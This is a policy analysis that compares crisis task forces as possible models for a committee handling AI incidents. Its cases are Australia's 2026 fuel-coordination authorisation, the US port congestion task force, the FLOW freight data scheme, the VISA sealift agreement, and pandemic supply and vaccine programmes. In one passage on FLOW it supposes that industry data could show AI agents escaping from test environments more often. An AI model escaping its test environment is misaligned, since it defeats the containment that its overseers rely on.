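Australian oil companies kept cooperating with the government during the investigation, which is relevant to the worry that AI companies will stop talking to the US government while the Federal Trade Commission investigates some of them. But the oil companies needed an authorisation that only the agency investigating them could grant. An AI company that reports incidents voluntarily gets less in return and may prefer to say nothing.

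The weakest part of the Australian arrangement was its public record. In 2020 the regulator tightened its terms after seven weeks and required the institute to report on every meeting and on any action the companies then took. The final 2020 terms also barred the companies from exchanging sensitive information about marketing or sales, according to the ACCC's *Oil companies authorised to cooperate to secure fuel supplies during COVID-19* (2020). The March 2026 announcement mentioned no duty to report each meeting, though such reports would have been the best evidence of what the coordination achieved.

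The institute asked for a final authorisation lasting 12 months, and the regulator took submissions until 14 April. PYMNTS reported that the decision was due in May, but the outcome is unclear. In 2020 the institute also asked for 12 months, and the permission it received ended about six months after the final terms came into force.

Other industries soon wanted similar exemptions. In April the Minerals Council, which represents mining companies, argued that large users of fuel should also be able to coordinate, including on maintenance schedules. Requests like this are a predictable drawback of emergency exemptions, since granting one to an industry makes it harder to refuse the next.

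### Shortages before and after

The authorisation did not end the shortage within its first week. Six days after it was granted, 608 of Australia's 7,798 service stations lacked diesel or unleaded petrol, according to Johnson in *Fuel crisis Australia*. On a narrower count that the minister read out in parliament, the number rose from 510 on 25 March to 521 the next day.

There seems to be no national count from before 20 March, so nobody can say how quickly the shortage was growing before the companies began to coordinate. The earliest figure, more than 500 stations on 24 March, appears in carsales' *Hundreds of Aussie petrol stations are out of fuel*. Diesel was the main problem, and later diesel figures allow a rough comparison.

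| Date in 2026 | Stations without diesel |
|---|---|
| 26 March | at least 334 |
| Early April | 312 |
| About 11 April | more than 170 |
| 15 April | about 2% of stations, or roughly 160 |
| 27 November | 89 |

The first figure is the sum of the state totals Johnson reported. The others come from The Nightly's *Chris Bowen says Australia has enough fuel for 39 days*, Michael West Media's *Energy crisis 'not over' as supply shocks persist* (2026), HVIA's *Fuel Security Update* (15 April 2026) and the Australian Government's *Fuel statistics* (2026).

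States counted stations without fuel in different ways, so small changes in the totals mean little. CGTN's *Fuel shortages in Australia spread to hundreds of service stations* (2026) reported 144 stations with no fuel on 6 April and 283 without diesel. If those groups do not overlap, the shortage had worsened over Easter, when, according to SBS, demand was 30% higher than at the previous Easter. Still, the number of stations without diesel roughly halved between late March and mid-April.

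### How much credit does coordination deserve?

Fuel was arriving in the country but not reaching the right places, and companies can fix that faster by pooling their trucks and tanks than by working alone. Energy minister Chris Bowen said on 26 March that Viva was supplying 43% more fuel to regional New South Wales than a year earlier, and Ampol 44% more to regional South Australia.

But a company can send more of its own fuel to the country without asking its rivals. Bowen's figures are for individual companies and compare March with the previous year, so they do not show whether deliveries sped up after 20 March. The ACCC's *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026) of 27 March described the permission but no deliveries arranged under it.

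Governments and companies also took several other steps at about the same time. Most of the dates below come from *Government responses to fuel supply constraints* (2026), a list by the law firm Allens.

| Measure | Start | How it could ease shortages | Did it need rivals to coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of part of the compulsory fuel reserve | 16 March | About 762 million litres became available | No |
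| Looser sulphur limit for petrol | 17 March | More fuel met the standard | No |
| Interim authorisation | 20 March | Companies could pool deliveries | Yes |
| Ampol's delay of refinery maintenance | Announced 20 March | About 300 million litres over the summer months in the north | No |
| Looser diesel standard | 24 March | More suppliers could sell to Australia | No |
| State backing for extra fuel cargoes | April | Importers could buy with less risk | No |

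At normal rates of use, the 762 million litres from the reserve would cover between five and six days of national petrol and diesel demand. Coordination could redistribute that fuel but not add to it. Prices had also risen steeply, which discourages people from buying more than they need, and panic buying tends to fade once tanks and jerrycans are full. Consumers' reports to the regulator about fuel peaked in the second week of March, before the companies had applied, although many concerned prices.

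Western Australia provides a partial test, because on 11 March, nine days before the national permission, its government set up a weekly group in which officials and companies shared information about fuel supply. The number of stations there without diesel still rose from 4 on 25 March to 40 the next day, though some of the increase may be due to a change in counting. In April the state required companies to hand over information about contracts, capacity and prices, with penalties for refusing, which suggests that its officials did not think voluntary sharing was enough.

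The evidence supports at most the conclusion that coordination probably helped some regional stations. The reserve, the arriving cargoes and calmer buyers could explain most of the recovery. Nobody has published the figures that would answer the question, such as how long independent distributors waited for a delivery before and after 20 March.

### Who gained?

Australians paid much more for fuel, and the regulator published prices weekly instead of quarterly to track the increase. The table gives average pump prices in the five largest cities, in Australian cents per litre.

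| Date in 2026 | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February, before the war escalated | 170.9 | 176.6 |
| 18 March, the day of the application | 234.1 | 275.7 |
| 25 March | 252.2 | 303.5 |
| 30 June | 151.5 | 173.5 |
| 22 July | 179.5 | 214.9 |
| 25 November | 200 | 252 |

By June, petrol in many capital cities cost about the same as before the conflict or less, according to the ACCC's *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026) of 12 June. This was partly because the government had cut the tax on fuel by 32 cents a litre from April, which lowered the price by about 35 cents once sales tax is included. Without the cut, petrol on 30 June would have cost about 187 cents a litre, 16 cents more than in February, so the market had not fully recovered. Prices rose again after half of the cut ended in July, partly because international prices were also rising, according to the 24 July edition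 of the report.

The weekly figures do not suggest that the companies used their meetings to raise prices. In the week to 25 March, the average gap between the pump price of diesel and the listed wholesale price fell from about 4 cents a litre to half a cent. The regulator had seen a more suspicious pattern before the authorisation. Pump prices normally follow wholesale prices a week or two later, but in March they rose almost at once. Some firms said that they were charging what it would cost to refill their tanks, so customers were paying the new price for fuel that the stations had bought before the increase.

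Price monitoring is of limited use here, however, because the four companies are also the major wholesalers and had stopped spot sales, so few deals took place at the listed wholesale price. Pump prices also do not show which distributors received fuel, which was the subject of the investigation. The regulator does not appear to have announced a result. Treasurer Jim Chalmers publicly warned the large companies not to use the permission to disadvantage independents, according to SBS's *ACCC to fuel companies*.

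The large companies gained some advantages over smaller competitors. They could lawfully learn about each other's supplies, and independent distributors depended on them for a share of the fuel. The conditions on the authorisation were meant to offset these advantages, but the public cannot see the deliveries that would show whether they did.

Farmers also gained, at the expense of some drivers. CGTN reported that the shortages in New South Wales in early April were largely due to suppliers giving priority to farms during the sowing season. This may have been the right choice, since farmers who miss the sowing season lose a year's crop. But it was a decision about who should go without fuel, and voters can hold ministers accountable for that but not oil company managers. A committee on AI incidents would face similar choices, such as whether hospitals or banks should get scarce engineers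 first.

### Malaysia's task force and the G7's refinery plan

Malaysia also created a joint response in 2026. Hassan Marican, a former head of the state oil company Petronas, chairs its Crisis Management Task Force. In June he warned that the largest risk was simultaneous pressure on energy, transport and industrial supply, and that shortages could reach medical supplies, food packaging and fertiliser, according to Malaysiakini's *Energy disruptions could spill over into food, medical supplies* (2026). The country's National Economic Action Council was working with industry to reduce the risks. There is no published evidence on whether the task force sped up any delivery, though a chair who knows the industry can spot early how shortages in one sector could affect others.

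On 2 October, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, said their countries would stagger refinery maintenance so that fewer plants would close at the same time, according to *G7 acts as global diesel shortage strains refineries* (Hislop, 2026). They also agreed to run refineries harder where possible and to release 100 million barrels through the International Energy Agency over four months, with much of the diesel coming in the first 20 days.

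Staggering refinery maintenance is a better case for coordination than most. Refineries have to close units for repair from time to time. A company can postpone its own maintenance without anyone's agreement, as Ampol did in March, when high prices gave it a reason to keep running. But it cannot easily see whether its competitors plan to close units in the same fortnight. An official who collects every company's dates can spot a clash and ask one of them to move. This also limits the risk to competition, because the companies do not have to show each other their schedules, which would reveal when they could charge more.

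The same design would suit AI companies repairing a shared software flaw. Each company could tell an official when its service will be offline, and the official could make sure hospitals always have one working alternative.

The G7 plan came seven months after the war escalated, when world oil stocks had already fallen by 507 million barrels. The release is about 0.8 million barrels a day, while stocks had been falling by an average of 2.8 million barrels a day. In the week to 25 November, the Singapore price of diesel was $139 a barrel, down 7% from the week before but still 56% above its pre-war level. The plan may have contributed to the price drop, but the release, the change in maintenance dates and ordinary shifts in supply and demand overlapped, so it is not possible to tell from the price alone how much the coordination of refineries helped.

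## Did logistics task forces clear the ports?

The US government's task force on port congestion won public promises from large companies in October 2021. The backlog at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach lasted about another year, and other causes probably did more to end it. A data-sharing scheme that came out of the crisis is still running.

### A task force without powers

The neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach receive 40% of the containers that enter the United States. Container volumes there were 40% higher in the first half of 2021 than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2021). This exaggerates the growth because the start of the pandemic had depressed trade in 2020, but Americans were also buying far more goods. Trucks and trains could not take containers away as fast as cranes unloaded them, so the terminals filled up and ships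 had to wait at sea.

President Biden created the Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force in June 2021. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg led its work on ports and trucking, while the agriculture and commerce secretaries covered food, homebuilding and semiconductors, according to the White House (2021). On 27 August John Porcari became its port envoy. His job was to get the many private firms in the supply chain to coordinate. Maritime Professional's *White House Working to Ease Shipping Bottlenecks* reported that the task force met weekly. As a coordinating committee, it could not order a terminal to open at night or a retailer to collect its goods.

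### Opening the gates at night

On 13 October company executives and union leaders came to the White House. The Port of Los Angeles promised to join Long Beach in moving towards round-the-clock operation, and the dockworkers' union said its members would work the extra shifts. Walmart, UPS, FedEx, Samsung, Home Depot and Target promised to use the new hours to move a combined total of over 3,500 extra containers a week at night until the end of the year, according to the White House's *Biden Administration Efforts to Address Bottlenecks at Ports of Los Angeles* (2021).

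That is about 15,000 containers a month. Seroka (2022), in *Written Testimony to House Homeland Security Committee*, reported that the Port of Los Angeles, which he directs, handled 811,460 container units in November 2021. Even if every promised container was a long one, which counts as two units, the pledges came to less than 4% of that traffic, and the share would be smaller with Long Beach included. November's total was also about 11% below the port's monthly average for January to October. These totals count cargo moved on and off ships, not cargo leaving by road, so they are an imperfect test of night gates, but they show no surge after the announcement.

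Long Beach had extended its hours in mid-September, but weeks later few truckers were using the extra time, according to Trucking Dive. The reasons were not new. The Congressional Research Service's *Supply Chain Bottlenecks at U.S. Ports* cites a 2015 Federal Maritime Commission study, which found that dock labour costs more late at night and that truckers cared more about gates opening earlier in the morning and staying open over lunch. A driver who collects a container at 2 a.m. also needs a chassis, the wheeled frame that carries it, and a warehouse with staff to receive it, so longer port hours helped little when these were unavailable. An AI committee would face the same problem if a developer fixed its software overnight but the hospitals using it had nobody on duty to install the fix.

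### A fee that nobody paid

The ports' next measure was stronger. On 25 October they announced that from 15 November they would charge shipping lines $100 a day for each container left on a terminal for more than nine days, according to Seatrade Maritime's *LA/LB ports to ditch never implemented container dwell fee*. The ports had developed the plan with the task force, and the harbour commissions that govern them approved it four days later, on 29 October. The commissions could probably act this quickly because they already had the power to charge and did not need the consent of the firms that would pay.

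The ports then repeatedly postponed the charge and ended the programme on 24 January 2023 without collecting anything. According to the Port of Los Angeles' *Container Dwell Fee Program to End January 24* (2022), ageing cargo had fallen by 92%, though the figures in between were less favourable.

| Date | Ships waiting | Ageing cargo, compared with 25 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2021 | more than 70 | no figure |
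| Mid-December 2021 | no figure | 47% lower |
| January 2022 | 109 | no figure |
| End of February to early March 2022 | 58 | 64% lower |
| Early July 2022 | no figure | 10% lower |
| Late July 2022 | about 20 | 26% lower |
| 21 October 2022 | no figure | 69% lower |
| 16 December 2022 | no figure | 92% lower |

The ship counts come from Heavy Duty Trucking, the trade journalist Margaronis and PortCalls' *LA port holds dwell fee as ageing boxes increase*, which may not all define a waiting ship the same way. gCaptain reported the December 2021 figure for ageing cargo, and Air Freight News' *Container dwell fee on hold through July 15* (2022) reported the early July figure. The rest are from the Port of Los Angeles, in *Monitoring of Backlogged Containers Continues at San Pedro Bay Ports*, *Container Dwell Fee Put on Hold Through Aug. 26* and *Container Dwell Fee Put on Hold Through Nov. 18*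 (all 2022).

The best evidence for the task force comes from the first seven weeks, when shipping lines expected a charge and ageing cargo fell by almost half, although retailers were also collecting their Christmas stock. The threat of a charge remained in place through 2022, but by early July nearly all of the gain had disappeared, perhaps because the lines had stopped believing in a fee that the ports kept postponing. Ageing cargo then fell again. Port officials credited the threat with contributing to the overall drop of 92%, according to Supply Chain Dive, but the same comparison in July would have shown little improvement. Because the threat was in place while ageing cargo fell, rose and fell again, it cannot be the main explanation for all three changes.

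The two columns also show opposite trends. Between January and late July the queue of ships shrank by about 80%, while far more cargo sat too long on the docks. The administration and its critics could each have quoted a figure that supported their view.

Official claims about dwell time, the number of days a container spends on the terminal, need particular care. On 22 December 2021 Porcari told a task force meeting that dwell times at the two ports had been cut by 125% and 140% in a month, according to FreightWaves' *Feds to provide $230 million to speed cargo through ports*. These figures are impossible, since a 100% cut would mean that containers left the moment they landed. Five days later the ports reported that ageing cargo was 41% below its October level, a smaller drop than in mid-December, and blamed the holidays for the slower progress, according to the Port of Los Angeles' *'Container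 Dwell Fee' Activation Remains on Hold* (2021).

### What else cleared the docks?

Rail delays were probably a large part of the problem in 2022, and a charge on shipping lines could not add locomotives or railcars. In July, containers due to leave by rail waited 16.4 days on average, up from 11.3 days in May and the longest since the terminal operators' association began tracking this, according to PMSA's *Rail dwell time reached a new high in July* (2022). Containers leaving by truck waited 5.6 days.

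Extra space may have helped the Port of Savannah, Georgia. The U.S. Department of Transportation helped the port set up four temporary container yards, and it reports that dwell times and the number of ships at anchor both fell afterward. Because the government supplied space that the port was short of, the claim that it helped is more plausible than one based on a promise, but the department did not compare Savannah with a port that had no such yards.

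The largest change was a drop in cargo bound for Los Angeles and Long Beach. By late 2022 retailers had full warehouses and were ordering less from abroad. Some importers had also moved their cargo to East and Gulf Coast ports while West Coast dockworkers negotiated a new contract. Both changes would have relieved the two ports without a task force. Nobody seems to have estimated how much of the fall in ageing cargo each cause explains. Ageing cargo fell fastest in the first seven weeks, when the threat of the fee was new, but most of that gain was lost by July 2022. The larger fall came after that, which is more consistent with weaker demand than with promises made in October 2021.

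The task force was slow, taking about four months to make its first big announcement. Long Beach had already extended its hours by then, though Porcari may have encouraged the port to do so. Without the task force, ports, shipping lines and retailers would probably have done much the same a few weeks later.

The companies gave up little. Walmart and Target already had good reason to get Christmas goods off the docks, and no company faced a penalty for missing its pledge. Large retailers with warehouses open at night could use the new hours more easily than an importer with one container and a small storeroom. Dockworkers gained better-paid night shifts, and their union had a place at the meeting, whereas the Australian oil committee gives no place to workers or motorists.

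### What FLOW left behind

Federal auditors had identified one of the underlying weaknesses, limited supply chain information, years earlier. GAO's *West Coast Ports* (2016) concluded that better information could improve the Transportation Department's work on freight. A retailer knows its own orders and a trucking firm knows its own trucks, but neither can tell whether next month's containers will outnumber the chassis available to carry them.

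In March 2022 the department launched Freight Logistics Optimization Works (FLOW) to combine this information. Importers report purchase orders, ocean carriers report bookings, and terminals report free space and gate traffic. Other members report available trucks, chassis and warehouse space. Firms send data daily if they have automated the process and weekly if they do it by hand. The federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics adds the figures together, removes the names and returns the totals through a secure website. Only firms that contribute data can see the totals, and the bureau publishes a FLOW product only with members' authorisation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of a Previously Approved Information Collection* (2026).

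Suppose the totals show that 30% more containers than usual will reach Los Angeles in six weeks, while the number of available chassis is flat. A chassis company can send more chassis there before a queue forms, without learning which retailer placed the orders.

FreightWaves' *Freight companies begin sharing capacity data with feds* reported that competitors in freight had long been reluctant to share such data. The data therefore has strong legal protection. Under a federal law on confidential statistics, the bureau may use it only for statistical purposes, and an official who reveals a firm's figures commits a felony punishable by up to five years in jail and a fine of up to $250,000. Courts cannot subpoena the reports, other agencies cannot demand them, and the bureau cannot fine anyone, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Frequently Asked Questions about FLOW*. An AI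 company that reports to the Super Intelligence Force has no such assurance, because one of the Force's four members runs the agency investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

The protections also limit what officials can do. If one firm were holding 2,000 idle chassis during a shortage, the bureau could not tell the port envoy which firm it was. A similar scheme for AI could show that agents were escaping from test environments more often across the industry, but it could not help responders stop a particular agent, because they would need to know whose it was.

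FLOW came too late for the backlog that prompted it. Members first shared data in August 2022, five months after the launch, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT, Supply Chain Companies Collaborate to Speed Up Movement of Goods* (2022), when the queue of ships had already shrunk to about 20. It has kept growing since:

- 18 founding members in March 2022, according to Heavy Duty Trucking
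- 36 in August 2022
- 53 in May 2023
- more than 80 in August 2024, including the five largest container ports on the West Coast, as reported in MH&L News' *DOT Expands FLOW to West Coast Container Ports*
- 86 on the current list, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Freight Logistics Optimization Works*

FLOW has also survived a change of president. In March 2026 the bureau sought to renew the scheme for up to 140 firms, each of which would spend at most 21 hours a year on it. This takes little of their time and keeps working relationships alive between emergencies. Its effect on congestion is harder to judge, because nobody has published a count of delays avoided. Members at an industry conference said that sharing data improved their forecasts, according to Transport Topics' *Industry Leaders Praise FLOW for Improving Freight Predictions*, but they benefit from the scheme. Members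 include Target, Samsung and Maersk, while small importers outside the scheme see none of the totals.

### Paying for ships in advance

The port task force had to ask for help after the crisis had begun, whereas the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA) settles the terms beforehand. The US government and shipping firms drew it up after the Gulf War of 1990–91 exposed problems in moving military equipment by sea, and the Department of Defense approved it in January 1997. Joining is voluntary, but a firm that has enrolled a ship must provide it if the department activates the agreement, according to the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)*.

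The military first asks for volunteers. If too few come forward, it can activate three stages, which commit 15%, 40% and then 50% of a firm's capacity, according to the Maritime Administration (2022). At the third stage, firms that receive an annual government payment for keeping ships under the US flag must commit all of the capacity covered by that programme. Contracts signed in peacetime set the rates or the method for calculating them, so the military and the firms don't have to negotiate prices during a crisis.

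In return, members get priority for military cargo in peace and war. Shippax reports that a newer charter scheme is open only to companies with at least one suitable ship in the agreement. The public probably pays for this through higher shipping costs, since US-flagged ships cost more to run than foreign ones.

Officials, firms and representatives of maritime labour plan together in a Joint Planning Advisory Group. Government officials chair it, set the agenda and must give the antitrust authorities a full record of each meeting. Members may not use it to negotiate contracts. The agreement provides an antitrust defence, much like the one for oil companies. It lapses after five years unless officials again find it necessary and the Justice Department again finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The current term ends on 1 October 2029, according to the Maritime Administration's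 *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024).

By 2022 the government had never needed to activate the agreement to get enough capacity, because members had always volunteered it. They may have done so because the government could compel them and had promised them cargo. But the work was paid, and carriers might have taken it without the agreement, so this record is weak evidence that the agreement speeds anything up. The agreement also can't provide ships that carriers don't have. The Maritime Administration said in 2022 that a long, major war would require more than 85 tankers for refined fuel, while the US-flag fleet sailing internationally had fewer than ten. It also warned of a shortage of qualified sailors.

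A version for AI could ask developers, cloud providers and security firms to commit engineers and computing power in stages, at agreed rates, in exchange for priority in government contracts. This would motivate only companies the government is willing to buy from. While the Department of Defense was barring its contractors from using Anthropic's technology, priority for defence work would have been worth little to Anthropic, even though an incident involving its models would require its engineers.

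## Did pandemic task forces deliver faster, and at what cost?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, fast delivery was more consistently associated with advance public funding than with joint government-industry membership. Operation Warp Speed in the United States and the Vaccine Taskforce in the United Kingdom paid for vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and both countries had one by December 2020. Project Airbridge, a US scheme that flew in protective equipment, began in about a week but probably did little for the hospitals that needed supplies most. The arrangement most like a joint crisis committee was a US agreement that let rival medical suppliers cooperate. It took almost five months to set up and has few measurable results.

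| | US voluntary agreement | Project Airbridge | Operation Warp Speed | UK Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Let suppliers coordinate medical goods | Fly protective equipment from overseas | Speed up vaccine development and production | Find and secure vaccines for the UK |
| Companies' role | Members, with an official in the chair | Distributors under agreement with the government | Contractors | Suppliers, with industry experts on the steering group |
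| Speed | 143 days from presidential order to agreement, 256 to first plan | About a week from idea to launch | 210 days from launch to first authorised vaccine | 229 days from launch to first authorised vaccine |
| Output | Five plans, new contacts, recommendations | About 1.1 billion items | Two authorised vaccines in 2020, 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021 | Three vaccines within a year of the first UK case |
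| Public cost | Staff time; companies paid their own expenses | $237.6 million | Almost $10 billion at launch, more later | Up to £11.7 billion, including vaccination in England |
| Reviewers' findings | Better communication with industry | Little effect on critical shortages | Overlapping work saved time, but production missed its target | Excellent work, alongside several other causes of success |

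The speeds are not directly comparable, because a vaccine trial takes months even when every official decision is instant.

### Permission for medical suppliers to cooperate

In early 2020 US states and cities asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for far more N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, than American factories could make. Some of the demand was probably duplicated, since a hospital that needs 10,000 masks and fears a shortage may order 10,000 from each of three distributors. The distributors could find the duplicates by comparing orders, but competitors who do that risk breaking antitrust law.

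Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, offers a way around this. It lets companies join a voluntary agreement with the government and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The sealift agreement also rests on this section. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) applied it to medical supplies in four stages:

1. FEMA certifies that the agreement is necessary for national defence, which in this law includes emergency preparedness. The Attorney General, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work.
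2. The companies that FEMA invites sign the agreement and join a committee. They can help to write plans but cannot yet coordinate supplies.
3. FEMA proposes a plan of action for one product or task, such as distributing masks. The Attorney General must make the same finding about the plan.
4. Each invited company signs the plan. The companies may then do what it allows, under FEMA's supervision.

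The defence is narrower than immunity. Someone can still sue a company that follows the plan, and the company must then prove that its action fell within the plan and that it obeyed the rules. The company loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to break antitrust law. For example, two glove makers that used a planning meeting to fix prices for their other customers would have no protection.

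Many of the medical agreement's safeguards resemble those in the oil and sealift agreements, including a government official as chair and oversight by the antitrust authorities. Companies also normally send sensitive figures to FEMA, which shares them as anonymous totals, much as FLOW does. When a company leaves a plan, FEMA asks it to delete what it learned about its rivals, except records it must keep.

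Setting all this up took much of the first year of the pandemic.

| Date | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2020 | The president delegates the power | 0 |
| 12 May 2020 | FEMA invites public comments | 46 |
| 5 June 2020 | Comments close | 70 |
| 17 August 2020 | FEMA publishes the agreement | 143 |
| 8 December 2020 | FEMA announces the first plan, for protective equipment | 256 |
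| 28 May 2021 | FEMA announces four more plans, one of them for diagnostic tests | 427 |

FEMA (2020) announced the December plan, and FEMA's *Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2021) announced the later ones. The public comment period took only 24 of the 256 days before the first plan. Much of the rest went on drafting and approvals, which a staff shortage may have slowed. FEMA's office for the Defense Production Act had four full-time employees when the pandemic began and borrowed 26 more, many of whom needed training in the law, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), a review by Congress's audit office.

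The plans produced little beyond meetings. The December plan let agencies collect suppliers' data to estimate demand better and coordinate distribution. The group on protective equipment then met until spring 2021 and passed on its recommendations. Groups on medical devices, test kits and drugs met between June and August 2021 and found no need to continue. A fifth group was still working on medical oxygen that September.

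Officials had used other parts of the same law to much greater effect. By the end of September 2020, before the first plan existed, agencies had placed all 25 of their priority ratings for masks, ventilators and similar supplies. These ratings, which move an order ahead of a supplier's other orders, covered more than 800 million N95 masks. Federal agencies also put about $3.1 billion into 60 projects to expand American production.

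American factories made about 46 million N95 masks in March 2020 and 281 million a month by May 2021. Four federally funded projects supplied just over 50 million of that monthly increase, or roughly a fifth, and manufacturers' own investments also contributed. Five of six companies that received expansion money told GAO that it let them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it. These companies had an interest in praising the programme, and six is a small sample. But they at least described extra machines and masks, and no one has shown that the voluntary agreement produced any.

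Congress gave the Department of Defense $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act to deal with COVID-19. The department spent about $200 million on medical supplies and $100 million on a loan programme, and used the rest to relieve financial distress among defence companies.

Priority ratings give no advantage when every competing order has one, but coordination can help. Ventilators and N95 masks both need meltblown fabric, a fine filter material, and early in the pandemic more than ten companies with priority ratings wanted it at once. Health officials worked with the companies to find other suppliers and other ways of making the fabric, and from spring 2020 agencies met to check how new ratings would affect supply. This coordination began several months before the voluntary agreement, so it did not depend on the antitrust defence.

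The agreement probably sped up very little during COVID-19, but it may help in the next emergency. FEMA officials say, plausibly, that it gave them a list of industry contacts, which they had lacked at the start, and that they could now set up a similar agreement faster.

Australia gave permission much faster than the United States. Its competition regulator received 33 applications to coordinate in response to COVID-19 in the six weeks from mid-March 2020, according to Gilbert + Tobin. It granted some urgent interim permissions within 24 to 48 hours and left the full review until later, as it did for the oil companies. The American process required antitrust findings before the agreement and again before each plan. Granting interim permission before the full review is better suited to an AI incident that lasts days, provided that the regulator can withdraw permission quickly. But 33 applications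 in six weeks is more than one per working day, and a regulator under that pressure may miss a harmful clause.

### Free flights for distributors

Project Airbridge started faster because FEMA signed agreements with individual distributors and paid for the flights itself. The distributors bought gloves, masks and gowns in countries such as China, Malaysia and Vietnam, and FEMA flew them to the United States. The project went from concept to implementation in about one week, according to an inspector general's audit quoted in Government Executive's *Coronavirus Roundup* (2023).

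The flights landed between 29 March and 30 June 2020 and cut the journey from around 36 days to about 4. According to HSToday's account of the audit, FEMA spent $237.6 million to move about 1.1 billion items, which works out at about 22 cents each.

The total is less impressive when broken down by item. According to FEMA, the flights had carried 937 million gloves, 113.4 million surgical masks and 50.9 million gowns by 18 June, but only about 1.5 million N95 masks, fewer than one item in 700. Federal agencies' priority orders covered more than 500 times as many N95s.

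In return for the free freight, distributors agreed to send at least half of the goods to existing customers in areas that officials had identified as most in need. They could largely choose which of those customers to supply and what to charge, although prices were supposed to be reasonable. They could sell the other half to anyone, anywhere. A nursing home without an account at one of these companies was not entitled to any of the goods, however badly it needed them. *Information Provided by Medical Distribution Companies on Challenges* (Maloney, 2020), a memo by the chair of the House oversight committee, reports that the agreements did not require distributors to disclose their prices.

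The auditors could confirm that distributors had delivered only 35% of the goods to designated facilities in the priority areas. FEMA had defined the requirements too loosely for anyone to tell whether the distributors broke the agreement, so the government had paid for priority deliveries without a reliable way to know whether they happened.

The auditors mainly criticized FEMA for not checking whether distributors needed the flights. The companies already had large and growing stocks in the United States, so the planes mostly added to them. The auditors concluded that the project appeared to have little effect on critical shortages and that the money might have done more good elsewhere. FEMA disagreed, citing disrupted supply chains and shortages among hospital staff.

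FEMA's evidence is consistent with the auditors'. Hospitals can run out of gowns while warehouses elsewhere hold plenty, and then the urgent job is to decide who gets the stock. Distributors had been asking for help with that decision since the start of the year. Their trade association arranged calls with federal agencies from 30 January, and the agenda for 2 March included a request for a single list of facilities with confirmed cases so that companies would know whom to supply first. On 28 March the association told FEMA that "the private sector is not in a position to make these judgments".

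Maloney, a Democrat, was criticising a Republican administration, and the companies she relied on had reason to blame officials for the shortages. The agendas and the letter are better evidence than the later interviews because the association wrote them at the time. They suggest that officials and companies talked for two months without settling who should have priority. McKesson, one of the largest distributors, said the work became more organised after FEMA joined in late March.

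FEMA accepted the auditors' recommendation to assess future partnerships before using them, including the alternatives, costs and the partner's stocks. A full study would have delayed the flights, but a one-page request for each distributor's stock of gloves, gowns and masks might have changed what the planes carried.

### How Warp Speed overlapped the work

Operation Warp Speed began on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the US health and defence departments. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, was a former drug company executive whom the government hired as a contractor. Officials ran the programme and drug companies supplied it under contract, so it was not a joint committee in the sense used here.

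A vaccine developer normally tests a candidate in animals, then in three phases of human trials with more volunteers each time, and builds large-scale production only when success looks likely. This order limits the developer's financial losses, because cheap early steps eliminate weak candidates before most of the expensive ones begin.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that companies in the program started large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. It also reports that some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies, though development otherwise followed traditional practices.

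If trials take eight months and preparing a factory takes six, doing one after the other takes 14 months and doing both at once takes eight. But if the vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working and the factory costs $300 million, a company that builds early will waste the money two times out of three. A government can agree to bear that loss because getting a working vaccine six months earlier is worth far more to the public than $300 million.

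Warp Speed also spread its money across several types of vaccine. If three candidates each have an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Candidates built on the same technology could all fail for the same reason, so choosing different types brings the real odds closer to that figure.

The government signed production contracts for all six of its vaccine candidates between July and November 2020, according to GAO. The US regulator authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December, 210 days after the launch. It authorised Moderna's a week later.

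Comparing Pfizer and Moderna helps separate the effect of purchase contracts from that of official coordination. Pfizer took no federal money for development, and its July contract would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses only if the regulator authorised the vaccine. Moderna received substantial federal support for development and finished slightly later. Pfizer's vaccine would therefore probably have arrived at about the same time without Warp Speed's management, although the contract reduced the risk of making doses early. Moderna, a much smaller company, may have needed federal help to run a large trial.

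Moderna also had a head start because it was working with the US National Institutes of Health before Warp Speed was conceived. Its representative told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the agency had already asked the company to carry out an exercise on a possible pandemic flu. When COVID-19 appeared, Moderna switched to the new virus.

Officials contributed most clearly to production. By December 2020 they had prioritized 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, and the Army Corps of Engineers was supervising construction at factories, according to FDAnews. Manufacturers told GAO that priority ratings helped keep their supplies steady. One warned that the ratings could leave less material for other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine, so some of the speedup may have harmed other patients.

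Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month, about a fifth of the target (Craven, 2021, *GAO*). One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. Trained workers were another constraint, and Candice Wright, an expert at GAO (2021), called people with specialised skills "really critical" to vaccine manufacturing.

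The contracts got work started early, but they could not immediately increase the supply of chemicals or experienced staff. AI companies would face a similar limit if an incident required hundreds of engineers who knew a particular system.

### Britain's taskforce and its reviewers

Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, set up the UK Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 (UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020). It launched on 17 April, but its first team lacked industry expertise, according to Kate Bingham, who later chaired it (*First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, 2025). Bingham had built companies that developed new drugs, and sat on the taskforce's outside advisory board of academics and industry figures. On 5 May the health secretary asked her to chair a revised taskforce that industry experts would lead.

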